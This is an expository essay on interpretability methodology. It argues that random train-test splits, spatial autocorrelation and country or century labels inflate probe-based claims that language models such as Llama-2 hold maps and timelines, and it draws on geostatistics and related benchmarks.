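# How spatial and structural autocorrelation inflates probe-based claims that AI models hold world models

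## Probes, random splits and the claim that a model holds a map

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a property of the world, such as a city's latitude or the year a person died, from the numbers a language model computes internally when it processes a name. If the probe also predicts the property well for names outside its training data, researchers often conclude that the language model contains a map or a timeline, which many of them call a world model. The best-known study of this kind is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023). They want to know whether language models form world models because the answer bears on the robustness, fairness and safety of AI systems. How much a good prediction proves depends on which names the researchers set aside for testing and what they mean by a world model.

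### Activations, probes and R²

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers then revises the list in turn, using the tokens that came before. The list at a given token and layer is called an activation. In Llama-2, a family of models whose parameters Meta made public in 2023, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version (7B) and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version (70B). Training adjusted the model only to predict the next token, and nobody assigned these numbers a meaning in advance.

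A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is its prediction of, say, latitude, and a further set of weights gives longitude. The language model itself stays fixed throughout, and only the probe's weights change during probe training. Most studies of place and time find the weights by ridge regression. Let *A* be a table with one row of activations per name, *Y* the true values for the same names, and *W* the weights. Ridge regression chooses

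$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting accidents of the training names, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. With λ at zero the method is ordinary least squares. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation within the training data: they predict each training name from all the others and keep the λ that gives the smallest error.

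The usual score is R², the share of a target's variance that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. R² compares errors with the spread of the data, so a high R² doesn't mean the errors are small. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) probed Llama-2-7B for the death years of historical figures and reports an R² of 0.78 with a median error of 95 years, on data that span nearly 2,800 years. A probe with the same median error in predicting the release years of songs from 1950 to 2020 would have a negative R².

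### Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets

Gurnee and Tegmark set out to extract "an actual map of the world" from a language model. They built three datasets of places and three of dated people, works and events. The world places come from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and include cities, lakes and buildings whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The United States dataset adds counties, zip codes and colleges, and the New York City dataset lists schools, churches, bridges and public housing from the city's open data. The historical figures are the 350 best-known people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with fame judged roughly from Wikidata identifiers. The other two datasets contain songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

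Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the model and saved the activation at the name's last token, at each layer. The last token is the natural choice because each activation in this type of model depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so no earlier token's activation can reflect the whole name. They then trained a separate probe for each layer. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The table gives the scores of linear probes at 60% of the model's depth, on names outside the training data. It also lists any grouping they describe for the split between training and test names.

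| Dataset | Names | Target | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B | Grouping in the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 | none described |
| United States | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 | none described |
| New York City | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 | by building complex |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 | none described |
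| Art and entertainment | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 | by creator |
| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 | none described |

The larger model does better on every dataset. A more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, adds little. For the 70B model, it raises the world score from 0.91 to 0.93 and lowers the New York score from 0.36 to 0.31. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving the name barely changed the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a poor score for New York because most of its locations are obscure.

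The scores are reproducible, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them. Barenholtz repeated the analysis on Llama-2-7B and obtained 0.87 for world coordinates and 0.78 for death years, compared with the published 0.88 and 0.79.

### How the study divides its names

A probe with thousands of weights per target can memorise much of its training data, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out, so only its score on names it wasn't trained on counts as evidence. The default split in each of their datasets puts about a fifth of the names in the test set.

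Gurnee and Tegmark's appendix describes two precautions. Many New York locations belong to a larger complex, such as a university or an airport, and the split puts all locations in one complex on the same side. It also keeps all artworks by one creator on the same side. They had added creators' names to distinguish works with generic titles, so the model reads "Stephen King's It" rather than "It". If King's novels were on both sides of the split, a probe could learn roughly when King published from the training novels and apply that to the test novels. The artworks still reach 0.79 and 0.89 with this precaution, so it does not by itself lower scores much.

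The appendix describes no grouping for the other four datasets, so a village can be in the test set while the next village along the road is in the training set, and a historical figure can be separated from contemporaries in the same way. Barenholtz notes that the training part of the released data contains items from every continent and every period. Barenholtz also scored the same probes under random five-fold splits, which divide the items into five parts by chance and use each part once as the test set. Probes on Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 for latitude and longitude and 0.78 for death years, almost exactly the same as on the released split. For places and historical figures, then, the default split behaves like a random split, which ignores how the items are related.

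### Three readings of "world model"

A world model, in the broad sense, is an internal representation whose structure matches the structure of what it represents, as a map matches a territory. Researchers use the phrase for at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

The weakest form of the claim that a model holds a map is *decodability*, which means that a simple probe can compute a property such as position from the activations. Many internal arrangements would allow this, including some that nobody would call a map. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses probes, among other tests, to predict the positions of objects from a model's activations. A high score on such a test suggests that the activations encode position linearly, but the test alone does not establish more than decodability.

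A stronger claim is that the model has *shared coordinates*, meaning that it places items in one coordinate system that holds across regions. The change in activations that corresponds to "further north" among French towns would then also correspond to it among Brazilian ones. This is what the word "map" suggests to most people. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They also conjecture that models use a mesh of reference points at several scales and represent each place as a combination of the points nearest to it, but they leave this for later work to examine.

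The third claim is *use*, meaning that the model's later computation uses the coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark state that decodability does not imply use. Researchers test for use by changing the activations and observing the output. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single neuron in Llama-2-7B at various values while the model completed sentences about the year in which a famous song, film or book appeared, and the predicted decade changed. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) used the same model and fitted a curve through the activations that traces release dates from 1950 to 2020. For each of 1,400 works, Modell added the vector for a chosen target year to the title's activation. The model then became more likely to answer with a year within two years of the target. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had vanished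 by layer 20.

This is good evidence that Llama-2-7B uses something that varies with release date, but it doesn't test for shared coordinates, because the works to which Modell fitted the curve already covered all seven decades. The evidence that models use something similar for places is weaker. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) took a model that processes both images and text and swapped the parts of its activations that mattered most to a location probe. When they replaced half of those numbers with numbers from a photograph of the Trevi Fountain, the model described Egypt's Step Pyramid as standing in Rome. Over 208 pairs of landmarks, however, the method changed the landmark's location and kept its name in at most 11% of cases, compared with 6% when they swapped the same proportion of numbers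 at random.

### What a random split can test

Autocorrelation is the tendency of items close together in space, time or another structure to have similar values. For example, if the air temperature is 20 degrees in one village, it is probably about 20 degrees in the next. A person who has the readings for every village but one can therefore estimate the missing reading without knowing anything about how weather works.

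Neighbouring places have similar coordinates by definition, and the activations for their names are likely to be similar too. Barenholtz argues that writers use similar words about language, culture and climate to describe places in the same region, and describe the people of an era in the vocabulary of that era. Under a random split, a probe is therefore tested on place names whose neighbours were in its training data, along with their coordinates. Historical figures in the test set can likewise have many contemporaries in the training set. In a decade with a full quota of 350 people, a random split that holds out a fifth of the names leaves about 280 of them for training.

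A high score on a random split shows that a probe can decode the positions of names surrounded by training names, but it cannot show that the model places them all in a shared coordinate system. A model with one coordinate system for the whole world would pass, and so would a model that merely gives similar activations to places in the same area, with no consistent relation between areas. To tell these apart, researchers have to leave whole regions or periods out of the probe's training data, as Gurnee and Tegmark also did in a separate check. No split of the names can test whether the model uses this information, because the probe only reads the activations and the model's output doesn't affect the score.

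Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A random split puts neighbours of the test locations in the training set, which can raise a probe's score. An R² of 0.22 for New York even with that advantage suggests that a linear probe can recover little information about locations within the city from Llama-2-7B.

### Splits in later studies

Several later studies reused the released data and its train-test split. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, extended the world-map experiment to many smaller models and found that R² rises steadily with model size. They followed the original splitting strategy and kept 20% of the names for testing, so their result shows how decodability changes with size. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score can't be interpreted without knowing what simpler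 inputs would achieve, and measures how well the spelling of the names alone predicts the same targets. This comparison also uses the published training and test sets, so it changes the standard for a good score, but test items still have close neighbours in the training set. Barenholtz used the released split for the main comparison and added tests with whole continents and periods held out.

Researchers who draw a new split sometimes describe it only briefly. Modell reused the artworks and the places in the United States (29,503 works and 17,381 places after filtering) and describes a "50-50 train/test split" without saying how the halves were drawn. The split may have been random, or it may have kept each creator's works together, as the original split did, which would change what the test scores for the artworks mean.

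Locatelli and colleagues sampled more carefully. They probed image models for the places where photographs were taken. To correct for the large number of pictures from European and North American cities, they divided the globe into cells, none smaller than a city-level administrative unit, and drew at most five images from each. From their collection of landmark photographs they took only one image per landmark, which removes the most obvious duplicates. R² reached 0.8 for landmarks and street scenes, and they report their full results as averages over five-fold cross-validation. This sampling reduces the number of close neighbours but does not eliminate them. If the folds ignore the cells, a test image from a cell with five images still has, on average, about three images from the same cell in the training data.

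## How nearby examples leak across a random split

A probe can do well on a random split even if the activations contain nothing about its target, because the names of neighbouring places tend to have similar activations. For example, a probe might predict average summer temperature from the activations for village names. Two villages in one valley have much the same weather. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the training data contain an activation close to the test village's, paired with almost the right temperature. A linear probe gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it predicts roughly the training village's temperature for the test village, and the error is small.

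Holding names out of training then no longer detects a probe that has merely memorised its data, because memorising also works for test names with a near-duplicate in the training set. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), which compares ways to split spatial data, describes how the test score comes close to the training score. How close it comes depends on how quickly similarity fades with distance.

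### Moran's I and the semivariogram

Moran's I compares each item's value with the values of its neighbours. For *n* items with values *x* and mean *x̄*,

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

The researcher chooses the weights *w*, for example 1 for every pair within 10 km and 0 for all others. The result behaves much like a correlation coefficient between items and their neighbours. It is close to 1 when neighbours have nearly the same value. If the values are scattered at random, its expected value is −1/(*n* − 1), which is just below zero.

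Moran's I depends on which items the weights count as neighbours, so the same kind of data can give very different results. AlphaEarth, a model from Google, turns a year of satellite images into a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding, for each 10-metre square of ground. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared neighbouring patches of ground and found a median Moran's I of 0.65 across AlphaEarth's numbers. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) used a 10 km distance band in a Romanian mountain range and found a median of 0.10. The two studies covered different areas, but the difference in distance probably explains much of the gap.

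The semivariogram avoids this choice by showing how similarity changes over all distances. For each distance *h*, it takes the set *N*(*h*) of pairs that lie about *h* apart and halves their average squared difference:

$$\gamma(h) = \frac{1}{2|N(h)|} \sum_{(i,j) \in N(h)} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

The curve is low at short distances, where pairs are alike, and rises as they become less alike. It usually levels off at the variance of the data, at a distance called the range. Knowing the value of one item barely helps predict the value of another beyond that distance. For dated items such as historical figures, both formulas use years instead of kilometres.

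Ratsakatika and colleagues mapped old-growth forest from satellite embeddings. The embeddings had median autocorrelation ranges of 9.4 km for AlphaEarth and 10.5 km for Tessera, a similar model, while the forest labels had a range of about 6.6 km. To test whether distances of this size affected the score, the team removed training parcels within a growing distance of the test area and compared the result with a control that lost equally many parcels at random. Relative to the control, the score fell steadily and levelled off once the gap reached 8 to 10 km. A model given only coordinates, a check the team took from a study of forest biomass, lost all its skill at about the same distance. The measured ranges were therefore a good guide to how far away a training example could still help.

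### A worked example on a line

Imagine a straight road 1,000 km long with a measuring station at every kilometre. The correlation between two stations *d* kilometres apart is exp(−*d*/50). If an analyst knows only the overall mean μ and the value *y′* at one other station, the best linear guess for a station's value is

$$\hat{y} = \mu + e^{-d/50}(y' - \mu)$$

The guess moves towards the mean as the other station gets further away. Its R² is the square of the correlation, exp(−2*d*/50).

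| Distance to the known station | Correlation | R² of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 10 km | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 50 km | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 100 km | 0.14 | 0.02 |

If the analyst holds out a fifth of the stations at random, about 96% of the test stations have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The analyst can predict these stations with an R² of at least 0.96, or 0.98 when both neighbours are in the training set, without knowing what the stations measure.

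If the analyst instead holds out a continuous 200 km stretch, R² in the middle of the stretch is only 0.04, even with training stations at both ends. The average over the whole stretch is about 0.25, because stations near the edges still have close neighbours in the training set.

Autocorrelation also means that 1,000 stations contain less information than their number suggests. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean equally well. For evenly spaced stations it is

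$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k}$$

where ρ with index *k* is the correlation between stations *k* places apart. For the 1,000 stations on the road it comes to about 10. If the road had a station only every 10 km, the 100 stations would also be worth about 10 independent ones. The extra 900 stations add almost nothing to what the analyst knows about the mean, but they raise the R² of a guess from the nearest station from 0.67 to 0.96. In the same way, adding more places to a probing dataset can raise the score on a random split even if the language model's activations are no better.

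The effective sample size of 10 applies only to the mean, and it differs for other quantities. Error bars also come out too narrow if researchers count every observation as independent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, compared all 40,186 pairs of 284 solar farms. They calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole groups of nearby farms, because pairs that share a farm or a neighbourhood are not independent.

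### Why thousands of activations make this easy

The analyst on the road knows which stations are close together, but a probe receives no coordinates. It can interpolate only if the activations show which training items are near the test item. Because each activation contains thousands of numbers, the activations can show this even if none of the numbers has anything to do with the target.

Ridge regression has a second form that makes this visible. With *A* as the table of training activations and *Y* as the training targets, the prediction for a new item with activation *a* is

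$$\hat{y} = (Aa)^\top (AA^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} Y$$

This gives the same predictions as the form with explicit weights. The vector *Aa* holds the inner product of each training item's activation with the new item's activation, which measures how similar they are. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, and the activations affect it only through these similarities. If similarity falls with distance, the prediction depends mostly on nearby training items.

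Suppose each of 4,096 numbers in an activation varies along the road as its own random curve, with the same correlation of exp(−*d*/50) and no connection to the target. One curve is a poor guide to position, because two distant stations can easily have the same value by chance. But if the probe multiplies the values at two stations and averages the products over all 4,096 curves, the chance matches largely cancel. The average is close to exp(−*d*/50), with a typical error of about 0.02, so it separates near stations from far ones out to about 150 km. As the number of curves grows, ridge regression approaches kriging, the standard geostatistical method for interpolating between measurements.

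A linear probe can then decode any target that varies smoothly enough along the road, whether it is rainfall, house prices or election results. About 40 waves of increasing frequency can reproduce 90% of the variance of a target with the correlation assumed here, and the probe can build these waves by adding and subtracting a few thousand random curves.

Activations in a language model are not independent random curves, and much of what they contain has nothing to do with place. Still, there is evidence that many weakly geographic features can together indicate a location. Barenholtz studied static embeddings, which are fixed word vectors learned from which words occur together. For each frequent word, Barenholtz measured its similarity to each place name and how well that similarity tracked latitude and longitude. Places whose names were more similar to "dengue" or "mozambican" tended to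 be further south. The correlations reached 0.45, which is far too weak for any single word to determine a coordinate.

### Spatial autocorrelation inside Mistral-7B

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, measured whether neighbouring places have similar activations in a language model. They gave Mistral-7B the names of 6,294 places in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in New York and three nearby states, and saved the activations at an early, a middle and a late layer. For each area, they calculated Moran's I, a measure of spatial autocorrelation, for each of the 4,096 numbers in a layer's activations. Of the 12,288 numbers across the three layers, 1,841 (15%) had a statistically significant Moran's I of 0.3 or more in at least one area.

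Part of this result follows from the wording of the prompts. To distinguish places with the same name, De Sabbata and colleagues added the Italian province, the American state or the country within the United Kingdom to the prompts, then averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt. Two towns in one province therefore shared some of their input text, which would make their activations similar even if the model had learned nothing about where they are. But the wording can't easily explain why one number in the early layer rose gradually from the north of Italy to the south, because the prompts included the province but not which part of the country it was in.

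The same number was very high throughout New York State and Northern Ireland. A probe could use it to tell northern Italy from southern Italy, but higher values don't mean further south anywhere else on the map. A probe can interpolate from numbers like this because neighbouring places have similar values, but they are not evidence of coordinates that hold across regions.

De Sabbata's team also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one input. They hoped that each feature would have a single meaning. Only 67 of the 32,768 features reached the same threshold for Moran's I, and the team suggests that geographical information may be sparse and diffuse in the model. However, 99.53% of the features were zero for every place name, so the 67 make up more than two-fifths of the roughly 154 that were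 ever active. One feature was high across southern Italy and low elsewhere, while another was high in both north-eastern Italy and north-western England.

A feature can have a high Moran's I without being a meaningful one learned in training. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports medians of 0.15 to 0.24 for features from several autoencoders trained on AlphaEarth, and 0.21 for a baseline in which part of the autoencoder stayed frozen during training. If the input varies smoothly over the ground, many combinations of its numbers will too.

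### When the target is location itself

If a probe predicts temperature well only because the activations identify nearby villages, its score doesn't show that the model represents temperature. This argument doesn't apply to latitude, because identifying nearby villages already requires information about where they are. A high score on a random split is therefore sound evidence that location can be decoded from the activations.

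Location is also an unusually easy target for interpolation. Neighbouring stations on the road may differ in temperature, but they are always exactly 1 km apart. A probe that copied the position of an adjacent station would have an R² above 0.9999, and one with a typical error of 50 km would still score 0.97.

The road also shows why a random split cannot establish shared coordinates. A probe can use the 4,096 random curves to locate a station between two training stations, but not one far beyond the end of the training data. There the activation resembles none of the training activations, so the probe's prediction falls back to the mean. If the activation instead contained a number that rose steadily along the whole road, a probe trained on one half could predict positions in the other half. On a random split, probes would score close to 1 with either kind of activation.

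The solar farms studied by Zhang's team show how blurred this difference can be in practice. The team chose solar farms because they look much alike everywhere, and used embeddings from models that had received no coordinates as input. They always put farms within 25 km of each other in the same fold. A ridge probe on AlphaEarth embeddings had a mean error of 180 km, compared with 236 and 257 km for two versions of Tessera and 392 km for the raw satellite values at the centre of each farm. Random guesses within the range of the training farms were off by 1,350 km, but that is a weak baseline because 231 of the 284 farms are in Spain, so always guessing central Spain would easily beat it. A permutation test gives better evidence. The team reassigned the locations of whole blocks of farms 999 times, and the error was lower with the real locations than with any reassignment.

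Removing training farms up to 100 km from the test farms generally increased the errors. When all of Spain was left out of training, the ridge probe on AlphaEarth placed Spanish farms 372 km from their true location on average, which is still far better than random guessing. The probe also had less than a fifth of the farms left for training, so the increase may not come from distance alone. The paper concludes that location can be recovered from the embeddings, but does not claim that they explicitly encode coordinates.

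### Two senses of "inflated"

A probe's score on a random split can overestimate how well it would do in new regions. On the road, R² is 0.96 or more under a random split, but about 0.02 at 100 km from the nearest training station. The drop is usually smaller with real data. In *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), the correlation between a model's predictions of fine-particle air pollution and the measurements was 0.79 when nearby sensors could be in the training set, and 0.69 when whole areas were left out. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) calls the difference between a model's errors under random folds and under spatial blocks a measure of "neighbor-reliance". One of its models predicted the non-return rate of small districts with a typical error of 3.9 percentage points under random folds and 5.0 under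 spatial blocks.

In the other sense, the score is correct. A random split estimates the probe's accuracy without this bias if the probe's future inputs will come from the same regions as its training data, and just as densely. For a similar reason, *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* separates judging the accuracy of a finished map, which requires a representative sample of the mapped area, from judging how a model would perform on independent data, which requires test items at some distance from the training items.

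Probe studies mostly suffer from inflation in this second sense. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² of 0.91 for world places is a fair estimate of how well their probe locates other places from the same list. But the score is interesting only as evidence about the language model, and researchers inflate their conclusion if they take successful interpolation as proof that the model has a map with shared coordinates.

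A random split does not always give a much higher score. *City landscape in sight* (2026) predicted how people judge the views from apartment windows. R² for how much people liked a view was 0.758 with random folds and 0.748 with whole blocks held out. The gap was largest for vividness (0.628 versus 0.562). A small gap can mean that the model relies little on neighbours, that neighbouring items differ too much to be useful, or that the blocks are too small to separate training items from test items properly.

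### City representations under different splits

*CityRep* (2026) gives the broadest comparison, covering eleven ways of representing urban locations as vectors, eight prediction tasks and eight cities, including London and Jakarta. For its main results, it divides each city into a 10 by 10 grid of blocks, holds out a fifth of the blocks for testing and trains a small neural network on most of the rest. With random splits of the same proportions, scores were higher for most tasks and representations, and the ranking of the representations changed. The increase was largest for population and land surface temperature, and smaller for GDP.

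*CityRep* attributes this pattern to how densely the tasks sample each city. London has 266,183 units for population and 295,364 for temperature, but only 2,977 for GDP. Temperature is an extreme case because the figures come from satellite data with a resolution of 1 km, about as coarse as the GDP data, so a single satellite reading must cover roughly a hundred units or more. A random split will put copies or near copies of the same reading in both the training and test sets.

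The benchmark also includes the same test with a 20 by 20 grid. The smaller blocks put the training data closer to the test data, which makes the split more like a random one. The table gives R² averaged over the eight cities. The coordinates-only representation consists of fixed mathematical functions of longitude and latitude and contains no other information about the city.

| Target | All eleven, 10×10 | All eleven, 20×20 | Coordinates only, 10×10 | Coordinates only, 20×20 | Tessera, 10×10 | Tessera, 20×20 |
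|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road density | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Population | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GDP | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Night-time lights | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Fine-particle pollution | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Land surface temperature | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

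For land surface temperature, smaller blocks raised the coordinates-only score from 0.38 to 0.72. This moved it from sixth to first among the eleven representations, ahead of every one that uses satellite images, street photographs or map data. The representation was the same in both tests, so the improvement reflects only the change in the split.

Tessera's scores for population and road density, by contrast, hardly depend on block size. Satellite images show buildings and streets, so a network can estimate both targets from the image of a place without using nearby places. The coordinates-only scores for these targets are low with either grid, probably because both change over distances much shorter than a block. Random splits can still inflate the population scores, because they put units about 100 metres apart on opposite sides of the split.

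Some of the difference between splits comes from how R² is calculated. *CityRep* notes that a few held-out blocks may cover only a narrow range of test values, and moderate errors can then produce a very low or even negative R². The benchmark therefore also reports the average size of the errors, which shows whether the predictions really got worse.

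## How a probe can turn country or century labels into coordinates

A probe can reach a high R² even if the activations show only which country a place is in, not where the countries lie. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection against their own result. They expect a language model to have a yes-or-no feature for each country, a direction in the activations that is present for places in that country and absent for all others. These directions would be almost orthogonal to one another, so a probe can weight each feature by its country's latitude, add up the results, and do the same for longitude. Every place then lands at the centre of its country, and the predictions form a recognisable map of the world. The probe would have learned that geometry from the coordinates that researchers gave it as training labels.

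### The score of a probe that knows only the country

Suppose the activation of place *i* in country *c* is the sum of a country vector *u* and other content *e* that has nothing to do with location:

$$a_i = u_{c(i)} + e_i$$

The country vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other and to *e*. Let μ be the mean latitude of a country's training places. A probe with the weights

$$w = \sum_c \mu_c u_c$$

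predicts μ for every place in the country, because all the other terms in the product of *w* and *a* are zero. Its errors are the differences between places and the means of their countries. The total variation in latitude splits into a part between countries and a part within them:

$$\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2 = \sum_c n_c(\bar{y}_c - \bar{y})^2 + \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{c(i)})^2$$

Only the last term contributes to the probe's error, so

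$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar{y}_c - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2} = \eta^2$$

The quantity η² is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Under a random split, nearly every country has places in both the training and test sets, and its mean hardly differs between them, so the probe's R² is very close to η². For a country with 100 training places, uncertainty about the mean adds only about 1% to the expected squared error. No prediction from country labels alone can do better, since the mean is the best single guess for each country.

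The derivation does not depend on the target being latitude. The same features would let a probe predict the telephone code of each place's country with an R² of 1, but this would not show that the model arranges countries along an axis of telephone codes.

The method breaks down for a country that has no training places. For a ridge probe with intercept *b* and penalty λ, the weight on a country's feature is

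$$w_c = \frac{n_c}{n_c + \lambda}(\bar{y}_c - b)$$

where *n* is the number of training places in the country. With *n* at zero the weight is zero too, and the probe predicts *b*, which equals the training mean if the other countries are equally large.

Gurnee and Tegmark see a similar problem with types of place, since a probe could add a latitude direction for cities to an unrelated one for natural landmarks. They tested this by leaving all places of one type out of training and measuring the proximity error, which is the fraction of all places predicted to be closer to a place's true location than its own prediction is. For Llama-2-70B on the world dataset, leaving out a type raised the average proximity error only from 0.113 to 0.147, where chance is 0.5. This is good evidence against separate directions for cities and landmarks, but it does not rule out country features. If "in Peru"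 is the same feature for a Peruvian lake and a Peruvian city, a probe trained on cities can place the lake in Peru.

### An example with four countries

If four equally large countries have mean latitudes of 10, 20, 50 and 60 degrees, and latitude has a standard deviation of 2 degrees within each, the overall mean is 35 degrees. The variance between countries is 425 and the variance within them is 4, so country explains 425/429, or 0.99, of the total variance (η²). A probe with one feature per country reaches an R² of 0.99 on a random split, with a typical error of 2 degrees.

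If researchers hold out the country at 60 degrees, the probe predicts the mean of the other three, 26.7, and is off by about 33 degrees. An error this large would reveal that the probe relies on separate country features.

But the countries at 50 and 60 may also share a feature, perhaps because people there speak related languages. In the training data, this shared feature appears in exactly the same places as the feature for the country at 50, so the data can't determine which of the two should get the weight. If the probe puts all the weight on the shared feature, it predicts 50 for the held-out country, an error of only 10 degrees. A ridge probe with a very small penalty divides the weight between the two features according to their strength in the activations.

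| Probe | Prediction for the country at 60 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Country included in training | 60 | about 2 |
| Separate country features only | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Shared feature, as strong as the country feature | 36 | 24 |
| Shared feature, three times as strong | 46.7 | 13.3 |
| All weight on the shared feature | 50 | 10 |

Each of the last three probes beats the training mean and moves its prediction in the right direction, although the model has no map. The probe would predict the same latitude wherever the held-out country lay. With real countries, a feature for Portuguese-speaking countries would pull the prediction for Brazil towards Portugal.

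A better-than-chance result on an unseen country is therefore weak evidence for shared coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark concede a similar point about their own tests, because a model could have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross country or decade boundaries.

### Do neighbouring countries share features?

There is reason to expect some overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The networks had fewer dimensions than words, so they could not give every word an orthogonal direction. They gave overlapping directions to words that often occur together, which helped with reconstruction. For instance, "December" made "Christmas" more likely, and the twelve months formed a circle. Language models also have to fit many features into limited dimensions.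 If they do it in a similar way, countries that writers often mention together will have overlapping features, and many of these countries are neighbours.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, looked for this overlap in two language models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. For each of 100 countries, they compared its distances to the other countries on the globe with the corresponding distances between activations. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.2. This means that, of two countries, the one closer to France on the globe also has activations closer to France's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was statistically significant for only 5 of 20 countries, and the team does not consider the result conclusive. The result suggests that the country features in these small models were not completely orthogonal but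 were far from forming a map.

Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture about a mesh of reference points is not clearly separate from the objection that the probe supplies the geometry. If the reference points are orthogonal directions for countries, provinces and cities, the mesh is itself a hierarchy of membership features, and a probe still has to turn them into coordinates. The mesh becomes a coordinate system only if the model arranges neighbouring points consistently or combines points to compute positions.

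Prieto and colleagues distinguish between *presence-coding* features, which indicate whether something is the case, and *value-coding* features, from which a linear function can calculate a number such as a coordinate. Their definition of value-coding isn't enough by itself to tell the two apart, because a weighted sum of country features is also a linear function and can predict latitude accurately.

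Their experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained a small network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, such as north-west, for the 1,000 most populous cities. They found the directions in the city embeddings that corresponded to the coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only these embedding directions, and to 22% when they removed only these, which is about what guessing among four quadrants would achieve. This network clearly used coordinates, but its task required them. A model trained to predict the next word may benefit from encoding that a town is in Peru without needing to encode how far Peru is from Chile.

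### How much country and century labels explain

Barenholtz measured how well country labels alone predict coordinates in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. An oracle was given each test place's true country and predicted the mean coordinates of the training places there. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 for both, and probes on Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, reached 0.76 and 0.79. The probes' R² values therefore do not require any information about location beyond the country.

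For historical figures, an oracle given the century of death reached an R² of 1.00 after rounding. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a century is already a date accurate to within 100 years, whereas a country's name does not contain its latitude. Dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, compared with roughly 450 years for the whole dataset, so the century label must explain almost all the variance. Even a label with just three values (before 500, 500 to 1400, and after 1400) explains 80%, slightly more than the 78% that a probe on Llama-2-7B achieves.

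Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage over static embeddings comes mostly from placing items in the right country or century. For historical figures, this overstates the models' accuracy. The probe on Llama-2-7B has a median error of 95 years, so at least about half of its predictions must fall in the wrong century.

Barenholtz also replaced each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the item's true country or century. This removed all ordering within those groups, yet R² for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, and from 0.78 to 0.94 for year of death. The differences the probe predicted within a country or century therefore made its predictions less accurate overall.

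### Ordering within countries and centuries

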